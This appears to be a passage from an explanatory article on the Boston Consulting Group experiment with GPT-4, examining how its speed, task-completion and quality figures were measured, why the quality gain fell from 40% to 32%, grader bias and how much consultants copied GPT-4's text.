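# Speed and quality gains from GPT-4 in the Boston Consulting Group experiment

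## What did the experiment ask consultants to do?

In May and June 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm, and a team of academics ran a randomised experiment on how access to generative AI affects professional work. They tested GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model and the most capable one available at the time. The participants were 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's individual contributors (consultants who do not manage others).

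The academics came from Harvard Business School, the Wharton School, the MIT Sloan School of Management and Warwick Business School, and they have reported the results twice with three co-authors from BCG. In a September 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) found that on tasks suited to GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers more than 40% higher in quality. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in *Organization Science* in March 2026, with the same figures for tasks completed and speed but an average quality gain of 32%.

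The "jagged technological frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between tasks AI handles well and tasks it handles badly, though people may find them equally hard. In a September 2023 post on his blog One Useful Thing, co-author Ethan Mollick compared it to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. His example was that GPT-4 wrote great sonnets but kept failing to write a poem of exactly 50 words.

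The experiment gave each consultant one of two sets of tasks, one within GPT-4's abilities and one beyond them. Of the 758 consultants, 373 got a business case designed to mislead GPT-4, and those who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who didn't. The other 385 worked on developing a new shoe, and the speed and quality figures come from this group.

### Enrolment and groups

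The experiment began with an email from BCG's chief executive, who encouraged individual contributors to take part. An enrolment survey was completed by 852 people, of whom 758 (89%) finished the experiment. In the survey, participants gave their office, tenure, gender, native language and education, completed several psychological questionnaires, and answered questions about their reading habits, including how familiar they were with AI characters in fiction. A few weeks later, they set aside five hours for the experiment itself.

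The researchers used stratified random assignment. From the survey, they sorted people by gender, location, time at BCG, openness to innovation and whether English was their native language, then randomised within those categories. This made it unlikely that one group would get, for example, most of the newcomers. The shoe task had three groups. The control group (130 people) worked without AI, the GPT only group (129) had GPT-4 but no instruction in using it, and the GPT + overview group (126) had GPT-4 plus short videos and documents on how to prompt it.

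The groups were well matched. In the published paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare them on five background traits and find no difference significant at the 5% level. The largest gap is in the share of women, which is 27% in the GPT + overview group and 34% in each of the other two.

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, BCG's 2023 account, describes the participants as junior volunteers with up to four years of work experience on average. The published paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, warns that more experienced managers might show different results. Volunteers may also have been keener on AI than colleagues who ignored the email. This cannot explain a difference between the three groups, since all consisted of volunteers, but the size of the difference may not fully carry over to the rest of the firm.

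### The drink and the shoe

Everyone first did the assessment task, which lasted 30 minutes and allowed no AI. The consultants imagined that they worked for a beverage company and answered five questions about a new drink. They had to give at least ten ideas for underserved markets, pick the best and defend it, describe a prototype, list the steps to a launch, and choose a name from at least four candidates. The grades on this task measured each person's skill.

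The shoe task followed and lasted 90 minutes. Its first five questions repeated the drink questions almost word for word, with a shoe in place of the drink. The other 13 were about bringing the shoe to market. The consultants had to divide footwear buyers into segments and choose the most important one, write slogans and propose ways of testing them, send their boss a 500-word memo, plan a focus group and list competitors. For the last question, they had to outline a magazine article of about 2,500 words on the whole process. They had an average of five minutes per question, which is not much for someone writing without AI.

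The authors sort the questions into four types:

- creativity, such as the ten ideas for a new shoe
- analytical thinking, such as segmenting the footwear market by users
- writing proficiency, such as marketing copy for a press release
- persuasiveness, such as an inspirational memo telling employees why the product would beat its competitors

The 18 tasks described in both versions of the study are questions about one product, and some depend on earlier answers. A consultant who chose a weak idea in question 2, for example, later had to write slogans, memos and a press release for it. The experiment therefore seems closer to one project from start to finish than to 18 separate samples of consulting work.

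According to BCG, the GPT + overview group's training took about 30 minutes and, besides the videos and documents, included a final practice round in which people tried GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just completed by hand. The drink questions in that task are very similar to the first five shoe questions, so this group had in effect practiced part of the test with GPT-4. Any difference between GPT + overview and GPT only therefore reflects practice as well as advice.

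### The tool

Both AI groups used GPT-4 through a platform that BCG had built on OpenAI's programming interface. It worked much like ChatGPT but logged every prompt and response, so the researchers could later compare what GPT-4 had written with what people submitted. Both groups used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with the default system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user types anything) and the default temperature (the setting for how random its answers are). Mollick stresses on One Useful Thing that the model had no special fine-tuning, and that anyone could get it free through Microsoft's Bing or for $20 a month from OpenAI.

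Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in the published paper that 97.6% of people in the AI groups used GPT-4 at least once during the task. The experiment measures the effect of having access to GPT-4, but because almost everyone with access used it, this is close to the effect of using it.

### What put a task "inside the frontier"

The team chose the shoe task because GPT-4 was good at it. In the published paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted a task as inside the frontier if pretests confirmed that generative AI could produce "useful, high-quality outputs" for BCG's kind of client work from straightforward prompts. They pretested both sets of tasks and revised them several times until each fell on the intended side of the frontier. BCG describes the shoe task as "designed to play to GPT-4's strengths". After seeing the gains on the shoe task, the researchers wanted another task that GPT-4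 could not easily complete from a pasted copy of the instructions. Presumably it could complete much of the shoe task that way.

The result is not quite circular, because the pretests were about the quality of GPT-4's output, and good output does not guarantee that a consultant with GPT-4 will beat one without it. BCG's consultants might have written equally good answers on their own, or checking and rewriting GPT-4's output might have used up the time it saved. The experiment could therefore have failed to find a gain, and its results are informative about how large the gain was for skilled professionals on work that suited the model.

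The experiment cannot show what share of consulting work GPT-4 helps with. To estimate that share, the researchers would have had to draw tasks at random from what consultants do in a month and count how many GPT-4 helped with. Instead, they built one task inside the frontier of what GPT-4 can do well and one outside it. Applying the 25% gain in speed to a consultant's whole week assumes that the whole week is like the shoe task, and nothing in the design supports that assumption.

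Dell'Acqua and colleagues write in the working paper that GPT-4 "proved surprisingly capable" and that they had trouble designing a task on which skilled humans would consistently outperform it. This is some evidence that tasks suited to GPT-4 were not rare. But they were looking for self-contained exercises that fit into a single session, and a client project that runs for months includes plenty of work that doesn't fit that description. Their difficulty therefore doesn't measure how common suitable tasks are in consulting.

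 It is an anecdote about a search, and the search covered only one kind of task.

"Inside the frontier" also describes only what GPT-4 could do in the spring of 2023. The published paper notes that a new model can move any task from one side of the frontier to the other.

People who know the work found the tasks realistic. Senior BCG staff who had once held the participants' jobs, and now supervised people in them, designed both sets. The published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* quotes a senior partner who called the tasks "very much in line with part of the daily activities" of the consultants. The researchers also surveyed 11 managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the skills behind the tasks matter for hiring, performance and promotion at the firm. An executive at a leading global footwear company checked the questions in the shoe task and said they almost exactly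 matched how the company develops a product. The only step the executive found missing was an evaluation of how the new shoe would fit with the company's existing lines, which the researchers had left out because the company in the exercise was fictional.

These judgments are some evidence that the shoe task was realistic. But the partner's phrase was "part of the daily activities", and neither the partners nor the footwear executive estimated how large a part. The missing step also matters because it would have required knowledge about a particular company that GPT-4 did not have.

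### Incentives

The consultants had reasons to try hard. Everyone who made an honest effort received recognition for an "office contribution", which counted toward the annual bonus. According to the published paper, the bottom 5% of performers lost this recognition, and the researchers' partners at BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also mention a small gift for the top 5%.

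None of these rewards depended on speed. Participants had to stay on the shoe task for the full 90 minutes, so consultants who answered the questions quickly gained neither money nor free time. This was deliberate and matches BCG's own practice. A senior head of office told the researchers that BCG does not consider hours worked when evaluating a team that delivered on schedule. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore say their results apply most directly to workplaces that value quality within a fixed time, and that the effects may differ substantially in settings such as piecework or call centres that track the length of calls.

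### BCG's role and the preregistration

BCG staff helped design the tasks, and the company delivered them on its own platform, collected the data and gave it to the academics for analysis. Three of the nine authors (Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and François Candelon) worked at BCG at the time. A fourth, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, disclosed in the working paper that he advised the firm on AI strategy. According to the published paper's statement of contributions, Lakhani and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua designed the experiment and led the analyses, while the BCG authors arranged access, made it possible to run the experiment and helped with some of the analyses. Harvard Business School provided funding.

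BCG advises clients on AI, so it had some interest in a striking result. There is no sign that this distorted the numbers, and BCG gave the unflattering half of the study as much prominence as the flattering half. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) also presents the two halves side by side. BCG's interest could most plausibly have affected the choice of tasks, which largely determined whether GPT-4 would look good.

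Before the experiment, the team filed a plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research. The plan set out the design, the experimental conditions, the outcomes to be measured and the main analyses, which makes it harder for researchers to try many outcomes and report only those that worked. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote to the published paper that the plan did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. Readers therefore have to rely on the team's account of its pretests for the claim that the shoe task had been judged to be inside the frontier before anyone saw the results.

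## What do "12% more tasks" and "25% faster" measure?

Both figures describe how the consultants got through the 18 shoe questions in 90 minutes. "12% more tasks" is about how many questions they answered, and "25% faster" is about how soon they reached the last one. The averages that Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in the published paper work out as follows:

| | Control | GPT only | GPT + overview |
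|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 18 questions answered | 82.4% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Questions answered | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Minutes taken to reach question 18 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| Minutes left for question 18 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 |

### More questions answered

The control group answered 82.4% of the questions. GPT + overview answered 11.1 percentage points more than that, and GPT only 9.0 points more. The average gain is therefore about 10 points, and 10 points is 12.2% of 82.4%. In questions, this is roughly 16.6 against 14.8, so people with GPT-4 answered just under two more questions in an hour and a half. (The working paper also gives the average as 12.5% in one place, but the results in its own table work out to 12.2%.)

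The estimates are fairly precise. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 7 to 15 points for GPT + overview and 5 to 13 points for GPT only. Adjusting for people's backgrounds, their familiarity with AI and their results on the assessment task lowers the gains slightly, to 10.5 points for GPT + overview and 8.2 points for GPT only.

In the 12% figure, each question counts as one task, so picking a name for the shoe adds as much to the total as writing a 500-word memo. If people in the control group mostly ran out of time near the end, they missed the longest question, the article outline, and the count understates how much more work the AI groups did. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, which graders scored separately.

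The 18-question limit also capped the possible gain over the control group at 21%, the result if everyone with GPT-4 had answered every question. A consultant who could finish all 18 without AI could not add to the measured gain, however much GPT-4 helped.

### Less time to reach the last question

Nobody could finish early, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how long people took to reach question 18, which they had made especially long to keep everyone from running out of work. The control group took 5,023 seconds on average. The GPT + overview group took 1,129 seconds less (22.5%), and the GPT only group took 1,388 seconds less (27.6%). The two reductions average 25.1%, or about 21 minutes.

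The 25% figure covers only the first 17 questions. The experiment could not measure how much GPT-4 sped up the article outline, because people who reached it had to stay until the 90 minutes were up. The consultants with GPT-4 had 25 to 29 minutes for the outline, while the control group had about six, and the extra time may have helped the GPT-4 users' grades on it.

Participants weren't rewarded for speed, so the timing partly reflects how they chose to pace themselves. Someone with GPT-4 could have used the time saved to polish an early answer and reached question 18 no earlier than the control group. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues say they kept everyone on the task so that the analysis would focus "chiefly on the qualitative differences" rather than on time saved. Speed was a secondary measure in this half of the experiment, though it became one of the best-known results.

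The business case given to the other 373 consultants offers a rough check on the 25% figure from the shoe task, because they could move on as soon as they finished. According to the published paper, consultants given GPT-4 and the overview took 30% less time on the case than the control group, and those given only GPT-4 took 18% less. The average, about 24%, is close to the shoe task's 25%. But consultants with GPT-4 also got the case wrong more often, so some of the time saved may have come from accepting a bad answer too quickly.

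### From time saved to work per hour

"25% faster" is a loose way of saying "25% less time". If a job takes 45 minutes instead of an hour, a worker can do four jobs in three hours instead of three jobs, which is 25% less time per job but 33% more work per hour. In general, if the time per job falls by a fraction *s*, work per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The measured time savings correspond to 29% more work per hour for GPT + overview and 38% more for GPT only.

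The 12% and 25% figures can't be combined into a total gain, because they come from the same 90 minutes and largely reflect the same increase in speed. Adding them to get 37%, or multiplying 1.12 by 1.33 to get a gain of about 50%, counts much of that increase twice.

A consultant who needs 5.5 minutes per question without AI would finish 16 questions in 90 minutes and would need 93.5 minutes to reach question 18. If GPT-4 cut her time per question by a quarter, she would reach question 18 after 70 minutes and finish all 18. She would have answered 12.5% more questions and needed 25% less time to reach the last one, which is close to what the experiment found. But her work per hour would have risen by 33%. The two extra questions result from that rise, so they should not be added to it.

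### People who never reached question 18

Without AI, the consultant in this example runs out of time before question 18, so there is no time to record for her. The same presumably happened to some of the real participants, especially in the control group, who left about three questions unanswered on average. Yet the timing analysis includes all 385 people, so the researchers must have assigned some number to those who never reached question 18. They do not explain how in the main text of the published paper, the working paper or its appendices.

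The simplest choice would be to record people who never reached question 18 as taking the full 5,400 seconds. This would understate how long they needed and, because the control group probably had more of them, would also understate the time saved. If, for illustration, 40% of the control group and 15% of the AI groups never reached question 18, and each of them needed another 1,000 seconds, the true saving would be about 28% instead of 25%. Using the time of each person's last answer would understate the saving further. Estimating how long these people would have taken could correct the problem, but the result would depend on the assumptions used.

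My best guess from the spread of the times is that many people in the control group were at or near the limit.

The control group's average was only 377 seconds below the time limit. A hard limit bunches times together, and the control group's standard deviation was 827 seconds, compared with 1,281 for GPT + overview and 1,494 for GPT only.

The limit also affects the effect size of the time saving. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a Cohen's *d*, which is a difference divided by the spread of the data, of 1.4 for GPT + overview and 1.7 for GPT only. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. But these values use the control group's spread, which the limit probably narrowed. Using the pooled spread of the two groups in each comparison gives a little over 1 for both, still a large effect.

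### Did instruction in prompting matter?

The two AI groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The GPT + overview group answered two percentage points more of the questions and took about four minutes longer to reach question 18. If the instruction had no effect, gaps at least this large would appear by chance 28% of the time for completion and 14% of the time for speed. On the business case, the GPT + overview group was almost five minutes faster, so there is little reason to think the instruction generally slows people down.

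### Do faster tasks mean more output for a firm?

If work like the shoe task filled 40% of a 50-hour week, doing it in 25% less time would free five hours, or 10% of the week. Whether the firm produces more depends on what people do with those hours and whether the colleagues who use their work can keep up.

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) examines this step in software development. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose platform tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

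Because firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use a "staggered difference-in-differences" design. They compared changes in output at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them or never did. This isolates the effect of AI only if output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. They argue that this is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilots delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so the evidence on cause and effect is weaker than in the BCG experiment.

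AI assistants, which suggest code to an engineer, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits (saved changes to the code) by 9% and pull requests (larger submissions for colleagues to review) by 5%. Only the rise in commits was statistically significant. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with less supervision, raised the same three measures by 30%, 20% and 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

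Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the issues (pieces of work that end with code going into use) and the whole projects or features that the firms completed. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no change in the predicted time to complete an issue, which suggests that engineers weren't hiding a gain by taking on bigger issues.

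The study attributes the gap for agents to code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Firms also did not clearly use the gains to reduce staff. The study rules out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9% due to agents, but its estimate for engineers alone is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

These numbers may change as the study develops. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November 2026 update with 655 firms and data up to August 2026.

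Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they estimate that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and of releases by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. They attribute this to AI and human effort being poor substitutes in making software, so the steps that still depend on people limit the overall gain.

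It is unclear how far this applies to consulting. The BCG consultants used a chatbot, which is closer to a coding assistant than to the agents that caused a backlog in code review. Software firms also typically have a formal review step, whereas a consultant's memo goes to a project leader or partner who may check it closely or barely at all. Close checking could create the same bottleneck, while light checking would avoid it but might let more mistakes reach the client. The shoe task can't show which would happen because it had no review stage. The boss who asked for the memo was fictional, and nobody sent an answer back for revision.

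Finishing tasks faster also doesn't necessarily mean a consulting firm completes more projects. A software company can release a new feature whenever one is ready, but a consulting firm sells projects with an agreed scope and deadline. If its consultants finish their memos sooner, it can take on more projects only if clients want to buy them. Otherwise, the consultants may use the time to improve their work or finish earlier in the evening.

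## How was quality scored, and was the gain 40% or 32%?

Both figures compare average grades on a 1-to-10 scale for the same answers by the same 385 people. The 40% comes from the 2023 working paper and the 32% from the 2026 published paper. Between the two versions, the researchers changed the grading, and the control group's average rose while the AI groups' averages barely moved. The published figure is the better one to quote, but the size of the gain depends on who graded the answers. It was about 18% when GPT-4 graded the full set and about 37% when a group of design students did.

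### From an answer to a score

For the published paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues hired ten MBA students from a top business school. Three of them graded each answer independently, without knowing whether its writer had used AI. They followed simple rubrics and scored each answer only on the quality its question was meant to test, such as creativity or analytical thinking.

Each rubric divided the scale into five bands. For analytical thinking, an answer scored 3 or 4 if it identified some of the relevant factors but treated them superficially or wrongly, 5 or 6 if it got most of them right but missed some opportunities, and 7 or 8 if it was accurate and comprehensive. The control group averaged 4.4, the GPT only group 5.7 and the GPT + overview group 5.9. By the graders' standards, GPT-4 raised the typical answer from fairly weak to adequate.

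Each answer's score is the average of its graders' scores, and a consultant's composite quality score is the average across the questions she answered. If three graders give her slogans 4, 5 and 6, the slogans score 5. If she answers 15 of the 18 questions, her composite is the average of those 15 scores. Leaving out unanswered questions keeps the quality figure separate from the 12% gain in questions answered. If they had counted as zeros, the control group would have averaged about 3.6 and the AI groups about 5.3, a gain of roughly 48%.

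The control group skipped more questions, so leaving out the blanks means the groups' averages cover slightly different questions. Comparing the groups one question at a time avoids this. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did so in the working paper with 108 regressions, which covered each question with both human and GPT-4 grades and three sets of controls. The AI users scored significantly higher in every regression.

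The MBA graders often disagreed about individual answers. The harshest gave an average of 4.0 and the most lenient 7.1. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from the answers themselves, averaged only 0.34. The researchers put more weight on another statistic, Gwet's AC2, which allows for harsh and lenient graders and gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.81, a level conventionally called almost perfect. But differences in harshness can't fully explain the low correlation, because Kendall's tau, which depends only on how graders rank the answers, averaged 0.38. Ignoring ties, this means that two graders put a pair of answers in the same order about 70% of the time.

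The graders did not know which group each answer came from, so their random errors affected all three groups alike. Averaging over three graders and about 16 questions also removes much of this noise from the comparison between groups, but it would not remove a preference that all the graders shared.

### Why the figure fell

For the working paper, two people graded each answer, and the graders came from BCG or a top MBA programme. The results of the two versions compare as follows:

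| | Working paper (2023) | Published paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Graders per answer | 2 | 3 |
| Source of graders | BCG or an MBA programme | MBA programme |
| Control average | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| GPT only average | 5.66 | 5.68 |
| GPT + overview average | 5.85 | 5.86 |
| Gain, GPT only | 1.56 (38%) | 1.31 (29.9%) |
| Gain, GPT + overview | 1.75 (42.5%) | 1.48 (33.9%) |
| Average gain | 40% | 32% |

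Nearly all of the drop comes from the control group, whose average rose by 0.28 points. This lowers the percentage by both narrowing the gap and raising the baseline that the gap is divided by. The answers seem to be the same in both versions, since the completion and timing results are identical, and so are the point gains when GPT-4 does the grading.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not explain in the published paper why they changed the main human grades. They also had design specialists regrade all 18 questions, which they say they did to address feedback about the subjectivity of their measures.

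If the team kept the original two grades for each answer and added a third, the third grades must have averaged about 4.9 for the control group and 5.8 for the AI groups, a gain of only 18%. But the BCG graders no longer appear in the description, so the team may instead have replaced some or all of the original grades.

The change also shows that the margins of error are too narrow. In the published paper, the 95% confidence interval for GPT + overview runs from about 31% to 37%. The working paper's 42.5% is well above that range, although the people and their answers were the same. The interval accounts for chance in how consultants were assigned to groups, but not for the choice of graders, which had a larger effect on the result.

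The 32% figure should replace the 40% because it is based on more graders per answer and has been peer-reviewed. Mollick warned in his September 2023 post on One Useful Thing that the working paper had not been peer-reviewed and might contain mistakes. Harvard Business School's 2026 retrospective gives the gain as "about 32%" and omits the earlier figure.

### Why 32% higher grades are not 32% better work

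A percentage only has a clear meaning on a scale with a true zero. A 1-to-10 rating has no true zero, but time does, so 25% less time means the same thing whether it is measured in seconds or minutes. If the graders had made the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 9, the control group would have averaged 3.4 and the gap would still have been 1.4 points, but the gain would have been 41%.

The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, instructing it to act as a harsh but fair writing professor. It still gave the control group an average of 7.1. The AI groups' gains were 1.35 points for GPT + overview and 1.22 for GPT only, not far below the human graders' 1.48 and 1.31. As percentages, they are only 19% and 17.1%, because GPT-4 scored the control group much higher than the human graders did. Measured against the human graders' average for the control group, they would be 31% and 28%.

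A high baseline also limits the possible percentage gain. A rise from 7.1 to a perfect 10 would be an improvement of only 41%.

The working paper also gives a figure of 46.6%, the average effect across separate regressions for each question. The average gain in those regressions is 1.69 points, or 41% of the control group's overall average. The 46.6% figure is probably higher because it averages percentages across questions, which gives extra weight to those where the control group scored low.

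None of these percentages measures what the work is worth. A client might pay twice as much for an answer graded 5.8 as for one graded 4.4, or might not notice the difference.

Comparing ranks avoids the problem that the quality scale has no true zero. Pairing each of the 129 people in the GPT only group with each of the 130 in the control group gives 16,770 pairs. According to the published paper's test statistics, the GPT-4 user had the higher composite score in about 93% of these pairs. For the GPT + overview group, the share was about 98%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report these results as rank-biserial correlations of 0.869 and 0.963, which are the share of pairs in which the GPT-4 user scored higher minus the share in which the GPT-4 user scored lower.

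By this measure the effect is very large, and the groups' scores hardly overlap. But the pairs compare averages over many answers, in which lucky and unlucky grades largely cancel out. On any single question, a consultant without AI would have had a much better chance of scoring higher. The consultants were also fairly uniform, with composite scores that typically differed by only about half a point within each group. In a workforce with a wider range of skill, a gap of 1.4 points would put the consultant with AI ahead in fewer pairs.

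### Regrading by design students

For the published paper, the team recruited five more graders with experience in footwear design. All five were students of product or industrial design at top programmes, though Dell'Acqua and colleagues call them shoe design experts. Three of the five regraded the answers to all 18 questions, with two reading nearly every answer.

In a separate exercise, all five graders rated the creativity of individual shoe ideas. The researchers split each consultant's list into separate ideas, about 3,850 in total, and shuffled them. Each idea received four ratings. The graders were told to ignore spelling and grammar and did not know that AI had helped with some of the ideas.

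| Graders | Material graded | Control average | Gain, GPT only | Gain, GPT + overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | All 18 questions | 4.38 | 1.31 (29.9%) | 1.48 (33.9%) |
| GPT-4 | All 18 questions | 7.10 | 1.22 (17.1%) | 1.35 (19%) |
| Design students | All 18 questions | 4.50 | 1.61 (36%) | 1.75 (39%) |
| Design students | Single shoe ideas | 4.04 | 0.47 (11.7%) | 0.57 (14%) |

On full answers, the design students' grades showed an even larger gain than the MBA students' grades did. On single ideas, the gain was about a third as large in points, but the graders came from the same small pool, so the type of grader can't explain the difference. These graders saw one idea at a time and judged only how creative it was, so both the material and the question were different.

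Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge this narrower focus in an endnote, which says the graders did not consider, for example, whether an idea would work as a business. GPT-4 may have helped less with originality than with explaining, organising and planning. Part of the larger gain on full answers may also have come from presentation, which counts for less when an idea stands alone. Separating these explanations would require knowing the gain on the first question alone when the same graders mark whole lists.

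### Do graders reward fluent prose?

GPT-4 writes smooth, well-organised text, and graders may give such text high marks even when the thinking behind it is ordinary. Blinding graders to the source doesn't prevent this, because they can still like the style.

The researchers tested the simplest version of this objection by running the answers through a spelling and grammar checker. It found no errors in about half of the control group's answers and in almost three-quarters of the AI groups' answers. Adjusting for errors made little difference. The gain for GPT + overview was 1.51 points before the adjustment, 1.59 after adjusting for the number of errors and 1.44 after adjusting for errors per word. (The starting point differs slightly from 1.48 because this analysis treats each answer separately.)

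This rules out typos as the main cause, but fluency involves much more than correct spelling. One result suggests that graders rewarded length despite instructions not to. Answers with more errors got slightly higher grades, presumably because they tended to be longer. Neither adjustment removes the effects of length, clear headings or a confident tone.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues' main reply is the regrading by design students. They argue that similar results from different kinds of graders are "strong evidence against systematic evaluator bias" and against the idea that AI text fools graders. This is a convincing answer to the worry that MBA students have peculiar tastes, but a much weaker one to the worry about a bias that most readers share. Business and design students would also agree if both groups liked polished prose. GPT-4's grades don't help much either, since GPT-4 may well favour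 text in its own style.

The other half of the experiment used a business case with a correct answer. Graders scored the recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence without being told which one was correct. Among consultants who got the case wrong, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after adjusting for background and earlier performance. This isn't proof of bias, because the graders were doing what the researchers had asked. But it does mean that a well-argued text can get a high grade even if its conclusion is wrong. The shoe task had no correct answer, so there was no way to identify such cases.

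How much this matters depends on the task. Fluent writing is a large part of a press release's job, so a reader who enjoys it is responding to real quality. In choosing the most important market segment, fluency mostly affects presentation. The researchers defend subjective grading by arguing that BCG evaluates this kind of work the same way, but they concede in the published paper that such measures "may contain evaluation bias" and call this a key limitation.

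A more direct test would be to rewrite the control group's answers in GPT-4's style without changing the ideas, then have new graders mark both versions. Any rise in the grades would measure the effect of style alone. Without such a test, the 32% is best read as a gain in how good the answers seemed to informed readers. The smaller but still significant gain on single ideas is the best evidence that some of the improvement was in substance.

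### Did the prompting overview raise quality?

In the published paper, the GPT + overview group scored 0.18 points higher than the GPT only group. If the overview made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1.4% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the overview made GPT-4 more useful.

The advantage is small, about an eighth of the gain from having GPT-4 at all. The evidence for it is weaker with other graders. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the corresponding probability was 4.9%. When the design students graded them, it was 7% for full answers (slightly under 5% with all controls included) and 29% for single ideas.

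Even if the advantage is real, better prompting may not be the reason. The GPT + overview group copied more of GPT-4's text, and in the working paper Dell'Acqua and colleagues linked such copying to higher grades. On the business case, where copying was risky, 60% of the consultants with the overview found the right answer, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 alone.

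## What did the consultants add, who gained most, and do the results hold elsewhere?

Most consultants given GPT-4 submitted text very close to what it had written. Nobody graded GPT-4's unedited answers, so the experiment can't show whether the consultants improved them. The evidence that weaker consultants gained most is also less reliable than it looks, because it compares people's scores with their own earlier scores.

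### How much did people copy?

In an appendix to the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measure copying with a score they call retainment. They compared each submitted answer with every response GPT-4 had given that person during the session. For each pair, they counted the fewest character edits (insertions, deletions, substitutions or swaps of neighbouring characters) that would turn one text into the other. They then took the closest response and calculated:

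retainment = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

An exact copy of GPT-4's text scores 1, and an answer with every character changed scores 0. If GPT-4 wrote 1,000 characters and the consultant's answer is the same length but differs by 130 edits, the answer scores 0.87.

That is also roughly the most common value for a consultant's average across all answers. The researchers describe this as essentially copying and pasting, and say that changing a few words is enough to bring an answer down to 0.87. This is true of a short answer, but a 500-word memo of about 3,000 characters would need some 390 character edits, equivalent to changing about 65 words. Different habits can also produce the same average. One consultant could average 0.87 by lightly editing every answer, and another by pasting 14 answers almost untouched (0.96 each) and writing two alone (perhaps 0.25 each, since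 unrelated texts still share some letters in the same order).

Retainment is an imperfect measure of who did the thinking. An answer that combines parts of two GPT-4 responses gets a low score even if the consultant wrote none of it. If a consultant drafts a slogan and asks GPT-4 to polish it, the answer gets a high score even though the idea was hers.

People who copied more of GPT-4's output got higher grades. The researchers' fitted line predicts a grade of 7.55 for someone who kept none of it (a retainment of 0) and 8.76 for someone who kept all of it (a retainment of 1). A consultant with an average retainment of 0.9 would therefore score about half a point more than one with 0.5. The appendix doesn't name the grader, but it was almost certainly GPT-4. The line predicts about 8.6 at a retainment of 0.87, which is close to GPT-4's average grades for the groups that used AI, whereas human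 graders gave those groups less than 6 on average. GPT-4 therefore seems to have given higher grades to answers containing more of its own writing, either because they were better or because it was biased towards its own style.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer two explanations for the heavy copying without choosing between them. People may have stopped using their judgment and accepted whatever GPT-4 produced. Or they may have prompted well, taken GPT-4 through several drafts, and kept the last one because it was good. The GPT + overview group copied more than the GPT only group, which fits both explanations, since the training could have improved people's prompts or increased their trust in GPT-4. The business case results slightly support increased trust, because the overview group got the case wrong more often than the GPT only group. But that gap was significant only at the 10% level,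 and the task was very different.

The timing suggests that people did more than paste GPT-4's answers. The AI groups spent an average of more than three and a half minutes on each of the first 17 questions. They presumably spent some of that time waiting for GPT-4, and they had no reason to hurry, but they also had time to read its answers, choose among them and ask again. The researchers could check the prompt logs to see how often people asked for revisions.

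The researchers have described working styles only for the 244 consultants who used GPT-4 on the business case. Some, called "centaurs", divided the work with GPT-4, for example by doing the analysis themselves and having it draft the memo. Others, called "cyborgs", worked with GPT-4 at every step, asking it to check its work and pushing back when they disagreed.

### What would GPT-4 have scored alone?

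The experiment doesn't show what the consultants added to GPT-4's work. For that, the same graders would have had to mark, blind, a fourth set of answers written by GPT-4 and left unedited. The researchers did ask GPT-4 the first shoe question in 100 separate sessions, but they used the results only to measure how similar the ideas were.

The quality gain therefore compares a consultant who has GPT-4 with one who doesn't, so it doesn't show whether the consultants improved GPT-4's drafts, left them no better or made them worse. The link between copying and grades suggests that editing didn't help much, but it is weak evidence if GPT-4 did the grading. This matters to a firm because, if GPT-4 alone would have scored as well as the AI groups did, most of the hour each consultant spent added nothing to the grade, although a client might still want a person to answer for the work.

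A later experiment included the missing comparison. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do short professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They earned $15 per task and another $15 if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the graders also marked answers the models produced alone.

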